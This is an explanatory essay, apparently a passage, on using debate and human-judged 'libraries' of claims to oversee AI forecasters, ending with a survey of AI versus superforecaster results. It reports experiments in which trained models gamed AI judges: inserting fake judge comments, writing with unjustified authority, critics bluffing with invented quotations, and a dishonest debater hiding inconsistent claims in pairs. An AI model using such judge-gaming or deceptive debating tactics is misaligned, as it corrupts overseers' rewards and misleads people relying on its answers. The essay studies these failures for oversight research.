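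A neural network can produce such a series easily. It represents sentences as lists of numbers, and a list partway between those for two sentences tends to give a sentence partway between them. If someone proposes that no claim depends on more than ten others, the network can take smaller steps and produce 11 sentences, or 100, that all mean nearly the same as the first. The number of possible sentences is finite, but far larger than any group a person could consider at once.

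Sorting the sentences by topic doesn't work either. For any two topics, some sentence will relate to both, so any boundary people draw between them will separate closely related sentences.

Irving therefore considered a weaker hope, which he called the n-way assumption. A claim may depend on any number of others, but the probability of the whole library can still be computed from the probabilities of all groups of n claims. This holds for some smooth series. Suppose that the first of 100 sentences is 90% likely, that each later one is 99.9% likely if the one before it is true, and that nothing earlier makes any further difference. Then the probability that all are true is:

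0.9 × 0.999⁹⁹ ≈ 0.82

People would only have to judge neighbouring pairs. If they treated the 100 sentences as independent, they would get a probability of 0.00003. Irving admitted that he could state the assumption only vaguely and didn't know how the computation would work in general.

### Three claims that agree in pairs

A four-sided die is enough to show that the n-way assumption can't hold for every library. Each face has a probability of 1/4. Compare two sets of claims about one roll:

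| Claims about the roll | Each claim | Each pair | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1 or 2", "1 or 3", "1 or 4" | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| "1 or 2", "1 or 3", "2 or 3" | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |

In the top row, a roll of 1 makes all three claims true. In the bottom row, a roll of 1, 2 or 3 makes exactly two true, and no roll makes all three true. The probabilities of each claim and each pair are the same six numbers in both rows, so someone who knew only those couldn't tell whether all three claims can be true together.

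Larger groups can fail in the same way. Imagine ten claims, each as likely to be true as false, with one rule connecting them. If the rule is that an even number of them are false, all ten are true with probability 1/512. If the rule is that an odd number are false, they can't all be true. Every group of nine or fewer claims has the same probabilities under both rules.

A dishonest debater could exploit this. Suppose the library contains these three claims about treatments for the same patients:

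- drug A works better than drug B;
- drug B works better than drug C;
- drug C works better than drug A.

Any two of these claims are compatible, but the three can't all be true. If the judge asks whether this part of the library is believable, Alice can present the claims in pairs, one pair at a time, and everything she shows will be accurate. Bob has to show all three together and point out that they form a loop.

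With 40 drugs in the loop, any 39 of the claims are consistent with each other. Bob could still win without making the judge follow all 40, by saying that the first 20 claims imply that drug 1 beats drug 21 and the other 20 imply that drug 21 beats drug 1. If Alice denies one of these summaries, he splits it again. His reply is short because the claims combine in a simple way and he knows where the loop is. If he knew only that something in the library was inconsistent, he would be facing an obfuscated argument.

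### How large the groups would have to be

Ordinary libraries can have the same problem as the die example. Suppose each of the 1,000 claims from earlier has a 1% chance of being false, and every pair looks independent, so any given two are both false with probability 1 in 10,000. If the claims really are all independent, they are all true with probability 0.00004. But the same numbers fit a library that has no errors with probability 9%, exactly ten with probability 1%, and exactly eleven with probability 90%, with the errors spread at random among the claims. People could judge all 499,500 pairs correctly and still not know whether the probability that every claim is true was 9% or one two-thousandth of that. This difference changes the score by 7.6, more than the 6.9 that kept the first-letter rule from beating the party rule in the example of the ten bills.

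Kaski and colleagues prove that finding the exact range of such a probability is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. The problem stays NP-hard even if people supply only single and pairwise probabilities and those numbers are known to be consistent. Checking whether they are consistent is also NP-hard. According to *Approximate Counting in Local Lemma Regimes* (2025), there is no efficient general method even for approximating the probability that a set of events all occur, unless problems that computer scientists believe to be intractable are actually easy.

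Small groups of claims are enough to judge the whole library under strict conditions. Barvinok (2025), in *Computing the probability of intersection*, considers events that depend on independent factors, such as separate coin flips, and that each share factors with only a few others. If every event is unlikely enough, the probability that none happens can be approximated to any chosen accuracy from groups of events whose size grows only with the logarithm of the number of events. In the library, an event is a claim being wrong. If each claim shares factors with up to five others, its chance of error has to be below 1 in 3,375 when it depends on one factor, and below about 1 in 11 million when it depends on two. A claim that is 99% likely to be true has a 1 in 100 chance of error, which is far too high, and the husky sentences share factors with too many others. Barvinok doubts that his bounds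 are the best possible, but some limit on shared factors is necessary.

Barvinok also recounts a 1990 proof by the computer scientists Linial and Nisan about events that may depend on each other in any way. To approximate the chance that at least one of n events happens, the groups need to contain on the order of √n events. A trillion-word library makes perhaps 50 billion claims, so each group would contain about 220,000, which would take a person roughly 300 hours to read. The resulting estimate would still be only of the chance that the library has at least one error. The chance that it has none may be so small that even a slight inaccuracy in that estimate would exceed it.

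In practice, people fill the gap with assumptions. *Let's Think Var-by-Var* (2024) describes a system that does this for everyday estimates, such as how long it takes to repair a laptop in Lagos. A language model proposes the relevant variables and how they interact, then estimates simple probabilities, and the system fits a joint probability model to those estimates. The answers are usable, but the proposed interactions determine whatever the estimates leave open. For the die, a model that allowed only pairwise interactions would treat the three claims as independent and put their joint probability at 1/8, when the right answers are 1/4 and 0.

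Shah doubted that an approximate assumption would be safe, because as AIs become more capable and search more arguments, they should eventually find some that exploit the cases where it fails. He saw three possible defences: showing that no such arguments exist, showing that a slightly wrong prior does little harm, or using larger groups as the AIs improve. Irving preferred a softer form of the first, but thought the whole approach might fail. He compared the problem to computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers. For a well-designed calculation, mathematicians can prove a limit on the total rounding error, so even a very intelligent adversary can't find inputs that exceed it. Developers could use a similar limit for the n-way assumption to decide how large a safety margin to leave. Finding that limit would first require understanding how the assumption fails, and some questions would still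 have to go unanswered.

### Beliefs that don't add up

A library can also be inconsistent without containing any false sentence, because its probabilities may not add up. Suppose an epidemic will peak in exactly one week of the year, and the library gives a 4% chance for any week people ask about. Each answer sounds reasonable, but the chances for all 52 weeks add up to 208% instead of 100%.

Irving calls this "lie via normalization" and pictures it as a closed ring of statements too long to fit into one debate. A dishonest AI can make whichever part is under discussion seem likely. Irving proposes sampling statements from all around the ring. If a random sample of weeks averages 4%, the estimated total for all 52 weeks is about 208%, and training can push the probabilities down. Sampling works even if the ring is too long to list, though it would miss excess probability concentrated in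 a few rare places. Irving thinks this kind of check is what judging the whole library would add to ordinary debate.

He illustrates the same difficulty with an argument by the economist Tyler Cowen about elasticity of supply, or how strongly producers respond to prices. In Irving's summary, government stimulus makes sense only if supply is elastic, and a higher minimum wage only if it is inelastic. Irving doesn't vouch for the economics, but if it is right, an AI that recommends both policies in separate conversations contradicts itself, and someone who reads only one of the conversations can't detect the contradiction.

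Hubinger suggested letting a debater cite what the opposing model would have answered to a different question, so that the judge could see both answers together. This helps only if the debater can show the judge the inconsistency briefly. Hubinger saw no way for the procedure to correct an inconsistency spread over thousands of answers.

### Bad priors and black boxes

Even if the mathematics were solved, people would have to supply the prior probabilities. When Barnes published the proposal, Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected that people are very bad at assigning priors even to fairly simple statements, which he called the main reason for having science. He also had no idea how to assign a prior to a large set of claims, even in theory, since any of them might interact with any others.

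Barnes agreed that people aren't necessarily good at this but replied that there is nothing better than the best prior people can form with AI help. If those people concluded that a neural network's prior was better than their own, they could adopt it. Barnes also saw science as a way of gathering data, which still leaves people to choose among infinitely many theories that fit the data. Barnes added that people judging large sets of claims would have AI help and would only need to judge changes, but wasn't sure how serious the remaining obstacle was.

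The reply about science is convincing where libraries disagree about past questions, because enough outcomes will correct a poor prior. It is weaker where they agree about the past and differ only on new questions, as with the huskies. The choice between libraries then depends on the prior, and if people's intuitions are wrong, checking against past questions won't reveal the error.

Letting people adopt the network's prior also brings back the difficulty that the library was meant to avoid. Barnes told AXRP that one library that fits the past extremely well is an instruction to copy the output of a big neural network. People would have to find this implausible enough for a library they can understand to win. If the network's advantage is only 0.0001 points per question, it adds up to 100 points over a million past questions, and overcoming that takes prior odds of about 10⁴³ to 1 against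 trusting the network, which nobody could defend. Barnes wanted a format in which any structure that people could extract from the network would produce a library that beats the instruction to copy it, and thought this "sort of doable" but very confusing.

Researchers can already test part of this problem with a library of a few pages, which people can read in full. They could compare readers' judgement of the whole library with an estimate assembled from small groups of claims. They could also plant loops like the one about the drugs, then measure how often debaters expose them and how long a loop has to be before debaters miss it.

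## Training against a judge who makes mistakes

Every check described so far ends with a person or a weaker model judging which forecast the library supports, or whether a change makes the library more believable. When developers consult a judge once, an occasional mistake does limited harm, because nobody shaped the answer to fit that mistake. Training repeats the exchange many thousands of times and reinforces whatever the judge approves, including what it approves by mistake. The search for a library has the same effect, because it keeps the drafts that the judge finds most plausible.

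Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right, 38% are wrong in ordinary ways, and 2% are wrong but written in a style that always convinces the judge. The judge approves 90% of the right answers and 20% of the ordinary wrong ones. After each round, developers keep the approved answers and train the model to produce the three kinds in the same proportions as in the approved set.

| Rounds of training | Answers the judge approves | Answers that are right | Verdicts that are right |
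|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 60% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 95% | 86% |
| 10 | 91% | 91% | 82% |
| 20 | 92% | 78% | 71% |
| 40 | 97% | 31% | 28% |

The judge never changes in this invented example. Training first removes the ordinary mistakes, which makes the model much better. But the convincing style wins approval slightly more often than a right answer does, so it gradually takes over. Someone who saw only the approval column would think the model was still improving at round 40.

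This is judge exploitation, a form of reward hacking. A more careful judge doesn't necessarily prevent it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that models trained against judges that reason before deciding also learned to write misleading outputs, which scored well on a widely used benchmark.

### Maths problems with hidden answers

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a debate opponent can keep a judge reliable during training. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the rewards.) They used competition-style maths problems with known answers, but in the debate runs they used the answers only to measure the effects of training.

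One debater, Alice, writes a solution, the other, Bob, critiques it, and the judge decides whether Alice's final answer is right. A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class learns both roles. The judge is the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stays fixed during training. The judge alone could solve 66.7% of the held-out test problems, and the model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The judge gives eight separate verdicts on each exchange, and each debater's reward is the share in their favour. If six favour Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.

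| How the model was trained | Peak accuracy on held-back problems |
|---|---|
| The judge sees only Alice's solution | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| Rewards based on the true answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the first method and the last. It made a larger difference after accuracy peaked. Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to declare problems flawed, to write with more authority than her work justified, and to insert fake comments from the judge or Bob. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained such comments. The judge's written explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Developers can watch for this warning sign without knowing any answers. With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as before, and Alice's accuracy levelled off instead of falling.

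This matters more than the two extra points at the peak. On questions whose answers nobody knows, developers can't stop training at the peak because they can't see where it is. The two-point gain is also less certain than it looks, because it comes from only three runs without debate and four with it, and the analysis overstates statistical confidence by counting repeated attempts at one problem as independent. The debate runs also used a quarter of the learning rate, so slower training may explain some of the delay in exploitation.

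In a side experiment with a fifth of the training problems, Alice's reward without debate rose faster in training, but her accuracy on new problems was worse. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a trick that fools the judge works on almost any question, whereas mathematical skill is specific to the problem. If so, a forecasting model could learn a trick on past questions and use it just as successfully on new kinds of questions, where people most need the judge to be right.

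Two simpler remedies failed. In one, the judge chose the better of two solutions, and the model exploited this judge faster than it exploited a judge who saw one solution at a time. That is discouraging for Barnes's plan to have people choose the more plausible of two libraries, though comparing maths solutions is a different task. In the other, Alice wrote short numbered steps, and her accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly.

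Debate overcame explicit instructions to mislead. When the prompt told Alice to give wrong answers, training against the judge taught her to ignore that instruction, because solving the problem was the easier way to win. This is a mild test, since a model that had acquired a hidden goal of its own might not give it up so easily.

### Why critiques needed word limits

In early runs without limits, Bob learned to exploit the judge's tendency to favour long arguments. His critiques grew longer until he won almost every debate. Accuracy then collapsed, according to Brown-Cohen and Kenton in a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Bob already has an advantage because he sees Alice's solution before he writes, while she has to prepare for any objection he might raise.

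Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced Bob's reward if he exceeded the limit. He could still reason privately at any length. The limits worked, but they didn't make him honest. He pointed out real gaps in Alice's reasoning, but he also quibbled over wording and sometimes wrote in bold or capital letters. One version of his prompt told him to confirm correct solutions, but he learned to attack them anyway because he was rewarded only when Alice lost.

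Brown-Cohen and Kenton can tolerate much of this because they keep only Alice's first answer after training. They compare Bob to a defence lawyer, who argues as strongly as possible whatever the truth. Bob can lie and still do his job, as long as Alice's solutions improve. They are less comfortable with the word limits, which may also keep Bob from explaining a subtle flaw.

A word limit that keeps the critic from overwhelming the judge can also keep out evidence, and this would probably be a bigger problem for forecasts from a library. In the heart failure debate, Alice needed only two short quotations to correct Bob. But it took 26 errors to overturn the earlier conclusion based on 50 small risk factors. A critic limited to 150 words would have fewer than six words for each error, and quotations would use up most of them.

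Another way to restore the balance is to let Alice reply. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to 50 words. Bob then bluffed, inventing quotations and falsely accusing Alice of misreading the problem. Adding a rebuttal made the judge's verdicts more reliable and raised Alice's accuracy almost to the level she reached with the normal judge and no rebuttal. With the normal judge, a rebuttal made no difference.

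### Critics that learned to mislead

*Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) reports a less reassuring result from training debaters in a similar way. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, and the judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. One debater proposed a solution to a maths problem and the other criticised it. In the longer version, the proposer then replied to the critic, and the critic responded last.

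The proposer's accuracy rose throughout training and ended between that of a proposer trained without a critic and that of one trained on the true answers, as the researchers had hoped. But after the first 50 steps of the longer version, the judge's verdicts became much worse, mostly because it rejected correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. It also learned to agree with the proposer in its first turn and then attack the solution in its last, when nobody could reply. The same thing happened more slowly when the judge was as capable as the debaters.

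| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Hard for the model at the start | Mostly within its ability at the start |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3-30B |
| Length of a critique | At most 50 to 150 words | At most 768 tokens, over 500 words |
| Last word | Bob, or Alice if she has a rebuttal | Critic |
| Debate runs | Four in the main comparison | One per version |
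| Judge's reliability | Held up | Fell sharply in the longer version |

Wells and colleagues blame the failure on the critic having the last word and being rewarded only for rejections. Both were also true of the standard debate between Alice and Bob, where the judge did not fail, so they can't fully explain it. The length of the critiques seems at least as important, since Kenton and colleagues saw a similar failure before they limited length. Differences in the judges may also have contributed. Wells and colleagues suggest penalising critiques that the proposer can show to be spurious, or having both sides make their final statements simultaneously, but they had not yet tested either change.

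The proposer kept improving while the judge was being misled, probably because the proposer's training compared eight attempts at each problem with one another. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones. A harsh critic might lower these rates to 30% and 10%, but the judge would still accept right answers 20 percentage points more often than wrong ones. The proposer stops learning only if the critic wins so often that this difference disappears. A judge too harsh to give reliable verdicts can therefore still be useful for training, but only if it is about equally harsh on all answers.

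### When a critic helps

A critic can also improve the rewards without being trained. In the May 2026 study mentioned earlier, Elasky and colleagues tested whether debate helps a judge label answers as right or wrong, using programming and logic problems whose answers a computer could check. They compared debate, in which a critic agreed or disagreed with each proposed answer, with consultancy, in which the proposer defended its own answer. The scores in the table average the judge's accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong ones, so a judge can't score well by approving everything.

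| Proposer and critic | Judge | Problems the judge solves alone | Change in score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 65% | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 52% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 59% | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 13% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 29% | +15.7 |

The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. In the two pairings that gained nothing, the critic and judge were about equally good at telling them apart, and the judge checked the solution less often once it had a critique to summarise. Where the critic helped, the share of wrong answers the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. In training, rejecting more wrong answers is more valuable than approving more right ones, because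 rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

Five pairings can't establish a general rule. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), an update by the same researchers that added maths problems, describes the condition as a minimum level of capability in the judge. The original pairings can't separate that explanation from the first one, because the most capable pairs were also the ones that benefited. Either way, developers can run a quick test before training to find out whether the critic classifies answers better than the judge and whether the judge checks what the critic says.

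Researchers disagree about whether the critic has to keep learning. In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) imitated training by picking whichever of up to 20 answers did best with the judge. Accuracy fell as they considered more answers, but not when they added a critic. Optimising the critic as well brought only small gains, which could be due to chance. But Kenton and colleagues found that an untrained critic did no better than having none, and concluded that Bob, the critic, must learn alongside Alice. Gould and colleagues' result is weak evidence that an untrained critic would be enough, because they used only ten programming questions and choosing among 20 answers puts much less pressure on a judge than full training.

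A wider gap between judge and debaters makes oversight harder. In *Scaling laws for scalable oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared debate with three other contests between an overseer and a stronger system: the party game Mafia, a hunt for hidden flaws in code, and a wargame. They measured the gap in Elo points, which are used to rate chess players; a 400-point lead means winning about 91% of the time. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary, debate had the highest success rate for a given gap, but the rate fell in all four contests as the gap widened. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect each generation of AI to judge the training of the next, which would at least keep the gap from growing without limit.

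### People judge better than some models

An AI model was the judge in all these training studies. The best recent evidence about human judges comes from Carro and colleagues, who collected 507 judgements across five procedures in experiments on little-known science and technology. They recruited people so that about half of each group started with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic aircraft have never existed. Each person chose between two more specific claims, read a debate about them, and chose again.

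Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be chance. The debate group was small (the percentages match 38 and then 53 right answers out of 92), and a judge who guessed would be right half the time. The result shows that debate can correct false beliefs more often than it creates them, but more than two in five people were still wrong afterward.

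AI judges had less to gain from debate because they often knew the answer already. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this may be chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, a drop that is not due to chance. When a prompt gave Claude Sonnet 4 a false belief about the topic, it was right 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when it supplies information the judge lacks and less well when it has to change a belief.

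Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias* (2026), give a reason for caution about human judges too. They reanalysed earlier studies in which simple methods had helped people check AI answers, and found that the people probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't. That advantage shrinks as models improve. The debaters in the experiments by Carro and colleagues also hadn't been trained against their judges, so nobody knows how well those people would have judged the answers of a model trained for months to convince them.

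### Panels of judges

If one judge makes mistakes, several might correct each other. Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and that a diverse jury might prevent this. Carro and colleagues tested the idea. When they combined people's verdicts by vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When they weighted each vote by the person's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Group discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after.

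Panels of AI judges did worse. None of the voting or discussion methods significantly improved their accuracy from before the debate to the final decision, and panels of seven were no better than panels of three. Forcing three copies of the same model to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, because outvoted judges tended to give in even when they were right. In panels of seven copies, outvoted judges changed their minds 16.5% of the time if they had been right and 8.6% if they had been wrong. In panels of different models, they changed their minds 11.1% of the time if they had been right and 27.8% if they had been wrong, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Those judges were also given different personal backgrounds to imitate, so it isn't clear which kind of diversity helped.

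The benefit of a panel depends on how often its members make the same mistake. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, gives a formula for K judges who are each wrong with probability ε and whose errors have an average correlation of ρ (a different ρ from the one that measured fragile arguments):

variance of the panel's error = ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K

With an error rate of 10% and independent judges, the variance is 0.090 for one judge and 0.030 for three. If the correlation between judges is 0.8, three judges reduce the variance only to 0.078 and seven to 0.075, and adding more never brings it below 0.072. In the study, the best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time and the best single judge 89.55%.

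Training makes shared errors a bigger problem than these figures suggest. Suppose each of three judges wrongly accepts 5% of bad answers, independently of the others. A majority would accept about 0.7% of them. But a model in training produces more of whatever the panel accepts, so that 0.7% could become most of its output, as the 2% did in the earlier table. A diverse panel makes such answers rarer, and so harder for training to find, but it can't guarantee there are none. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters argued for assigned claims and didn't search for ones a panel would get wrong. Voudouris and colleagues consider such a search the crucial test.

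### Errors that people share

More judges and repeated questions can average out random mistakes, but not mistakes that nearly everyone makes. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, asks how a debate could be safe despite them. He assumes that people answer at most a small share, ε, of questions wrongly, but that nobody knows which ones. The protocol adds a rule for Bob, who is trying to refute Alice:

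1. Bob chooses a test that picks out questions on which he says people are wrong.
2. The test may pick out no more than a share ε of all questions.
3. If the debate reaches one of those questions, Bob can replace the human answer with any answer he likes.

When both debaters play perfectly, Alice can win only if her argument would survive any set of human errors of that size. Writing such a test for every question would take far too long, so Irving suggests using a saved copy of Bob, called Cliff. Cliff starts afresh on each question and decides whether to reject the human answer. Developers ask him about a random sample of questions to check that he doesn't reject too many answers. The weakness is that Cliff has to work out his strategy before he knows where the debate will go.

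A deeper problem is that "all questions" is ambiguous. People might be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but debaters trained to win could steer every debate into that 1%. The judge would then be wrong every time even though the assumption was true. Measuring errors on the questions that debates reach avoids this, but those questions may be strange, with no record of how well people answer them.

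One commenter pointed out that the rule could also make Alice's task hopeless. If the errors are a share of a very large set, Bob can reject every human answer that bears on one narrow question. Even if ε were one in a million, Bob could overrule people's judgement of 50,000 of the library's roughly 50 billion claims, and the heart failure forecast used only four passages. The same commenter asked how anyone could measure ε without knowing the right answers. The reply was that larger teams of experts with more time could check some of the answers, or that developers could raise ε until the system stopped being useful and then lower it a little. The second method sets the safety margin by how much usefulness is lost, so it can't show whether the margin is large enough.

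Judging with a library may also be especially hard for people, because the judge has to suppose that the library is true and decide what would follow. That takes counterfactual reasoning, and *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026) lists limited counterfactual reasoning among five weaknesses of human supervision.

### From right answers to right odds

Judge exploitation is almost certainly a danger in forecasting, as it is in maths. A forecaster rewarded for a judge's approval has as much reason as Alice to sound authoritative, and the judge has less to check. One wrong step can refute a solution in maths, but a forecast combines many overlapping pieces of evidence, like the two risks of the heart failure patient. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the lack of a good way to combine correlated evidence as a reason debate may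 fail. It is much less certain that debate's protection carries over to forecasting. Kenton and colleagues warn that, without a definite answer to test the argument against, an AI judge may find it much harder to tell persuasive reasoning from sound reasoning.

Exploitation would also be harder to detect. Kenton and colleagues could compare each verdict with the true answer. But one patient's outcome can't show whether the judge was right to approve a 31% forecast, so developers can only look at averages over many forecasts.

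Suppose the true chance is 31% for every patient in a group, and the judge prefers forecasts of 38%. As calculated earlier, that error adds only about 0.005 to the expected Brier score, while luck shifts the difference between the two forecasts' scores by about 0.065 on a single patient. It would take about 700 patients for the average difference to reach twice its standard error. If the judge preferred confident forecasts and approved 5%, about 50 patients would be enough. Large distortions would therefore show up fairly soon in a hospital, where outcomes arrive within 30 days. With forecasts about the next decade, people might act on the forecasts long before the distortions showed up.

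One advantage of debate over training on real outcomes is that the forecaster can't learn past outcomes from its rewards, because the judge never sees them. Wells and colleagues note that this makes overfitting less of a worry on a forecasting dataset. Developers who keep the outcomes out of training can use them afterwards to check whether the judge still favors the better forecasts.

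## Testing the forecasts against outcomes and the best human forecasters

Outcomes can test the whole method as well as the judge. If forecasts from a library are less accurate than those of a good human team or an ordinary trained model, the method has failed at its main purpose, however carefully people checked the library. The large forecasting tournaments show how accurate Christiano's library would have to be, though they don't test anything like it. Several AI systems now forecast about as well as superforecasters, people whose records were among the most accurate in earlier tournaments.

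### Level with the best human forecasters

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, several systems on the institute's public leaderboard were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi AI's system ranked highest. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would still often produce a gap as large as the one observed (p = 0.41). The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were lower, between 0.14 and 0.16, so a real difference is more plausible for them.

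ForecastBench asks two types of question. A program writes the *dataset questions* from templates, using regularly updated records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflicts. The *market questions* come from websites where people forecast or bet on public events. On a betting market, a price of 36 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if an event happens amounts to a forecast of 36%. The institute considers market questions the better test of judgement because they often concern one-off events. Forecasters can do well on dataset questions mostly by looking up figures and working out base rates, which suits language models. In July, Cassi AI's system became the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

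The Forecasting Research Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions for this comparison in 2024, and it announced a new round for autumn 2026. Its earlier post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, says that the superforecasters and the latest models had answered no questions in common. The leaderboard therefore adjusts every score for question difficulty. For market questions, it subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's.

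*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) analyzes the leaderboard's data. The human baseline comes from 39 superforecasters who each answered once, in July 2024. On the 57 of their market questions that have since resolved, they scored 0.083 and the market scored 0.100, a lead of 0.017. Cassi AI's system ranks higher because it led the market by 0.022, which is 0.005 more, but on different questions.

For each comparison, the forecasting website Metaculus has ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions as the AI systems, or bots. It hides the professionals' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. Metaculus picks the ten best bots using questions the professionals don't answer, then combines the forecasts within each group of ten, taking the median for yes-or-no questions. The bots' score on a yes-or-no question is 100 × ln(b/h), where b is the probability the bots gave to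 what happened and h is the probability the professionals gave. The last column of the table converts each average score into probabilities.

| Season | Bots' average score | What the bots would have given an outcome that the professionals gave 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 44.7% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 45.7% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 41.9% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 40.9% |
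| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 49.9% |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports the latest figure, a lead for the professionals of 0.26 points per question. The lead is far from significant (p = 0.935). That p-value implies a margin of error of about six points, so either side could really be ahead by several points. Still, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, down from nine in spring.

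Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to everyone. De Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on 20 August 2026 bots held five of the top ten places, including first. De Neufville works with a company that builds forecasting bots, but had written a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

Such rankings depend heavily on which people the AI is compared with. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's bots would have ranked 33rd among 1,130 people in the spring Cup, in the top 3%. It would also have ranked 33rd among the 54 people who forecast more than three quarters of the questions, which is below the middle.

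### An old baseline and a borrowed price

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, replied to the ForecastBench announcement in *Not So Fast*. It first objects that AI systems keep improving while the human scores date from 2024. The superforecasters also worked largely alone, although randomised trials in an earlier project found that teams consistently beat individuals, and they barely updated their forecasts.

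The Metaculus results resolve much of this, because they compare the bots with the combined forecasts of current professionals. Good Judgment cited Metaculus as still finding a large human lead, which was true in 2025 but not in either 2026 tournament. But the median of ten forecasts may not capture everything a discussion adds, so a human team that argues and keeps updating might still do better than the bots.

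Good Judgment also objects to the questions. The institute's examples of market questions include whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest on record. A database can settle either one, whereas Good Judgment's clients ask about new geopolitical situations with little data. The Metaculus tournaments cover more subjects, but their questions resolve within months, so this objection is stronger than the first. The evidence supports parity on short-term public questions but shows little about other kinds of questions.

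The third objection is that systems may be copying the market. ForecastBench shows forecasters a recent market price, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test of forecasts of US interest-rate decisions. An AI system did about as well as the market, and it wrote in its explanations that it had relied heavily on market-based trackers. Superforecasters did better than the market. Before the September 2025 decision, they were 100% sure of a cut, while the market probability was in the low 90s. But the extra confidence improved their score only slightly, since going from 92% to 100% on an event that happens improves the Brier score by 0.0064. The test also covered little more than a dozen decisions.

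The superforecasters on ForecastBench saw the market price too, so copying the price can't explain why an AI system matches them. But it is unclear what either adds to the price. Dominus tested 527 forecasters that had each answered at least 50 resolved market questions. After a correction for running so many tests, 442 were worse than the market and none was better. Cassi AI's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) would each count as better than the market if tested alone, and other people had singled out both before Dominus ran the analysis. However, about 90 forecasters weren't clearly worse than the market, and luck alone would make about two in a group that size look better.

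The leaderboard scores forecasters against the price on the day of their deadline, but the price they saw was from ten days earlier. This makes the test harder than the one Dominus describes, a comparison with the price that forecasters saw. The later price has a Brier score of 0.077 and the earlier one 0.084, so anyone who copied the price they saw would finish about 0.008 behind. The institute's defense is that systems with search tools could look up the later price. Both leads would be larger against the earlier price, but 75% of the entries on the published leaderboard did no better than they would have by copying it.

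ForecastBench runs its own baseline models with and without the market price. On the leaderboard's 100-point index, where always forecasting 50% scores 50, these models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. A test of a library should therefore keep market prices out of both the library and the questions. An instruction to start from the market's odds, like the one in ForecastCompass's notes, would produce good scores without containing any knowledge of the subject, and it would be useless on questions that no market covers.

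### How the leading systems forecast

The strongest systems combine one or more language models with software that controls what to look up and how to combine the answers. Cassi AI's system, for instance, writes smaller questions and search queries, retrieves recent articles and discards the irrelevant ones. Several models then make forecasts, and another model uses their reasoning to produce the final number.

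In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) rebuilt two other leading systems from published descriptions. In their version of the AIA Forecaster, ten agents each run up to six searches and make a forecast. A supervising model finds where the forecasts disagree and runs up to three more searches. It replaces the agents' average with its own forecast only if it is highly confident. A final correction moves probabilities further from 50%, because averages tend to be too close to it. Their version of xAI's system makes eight independent forecasts and averages them, with no supervisor.

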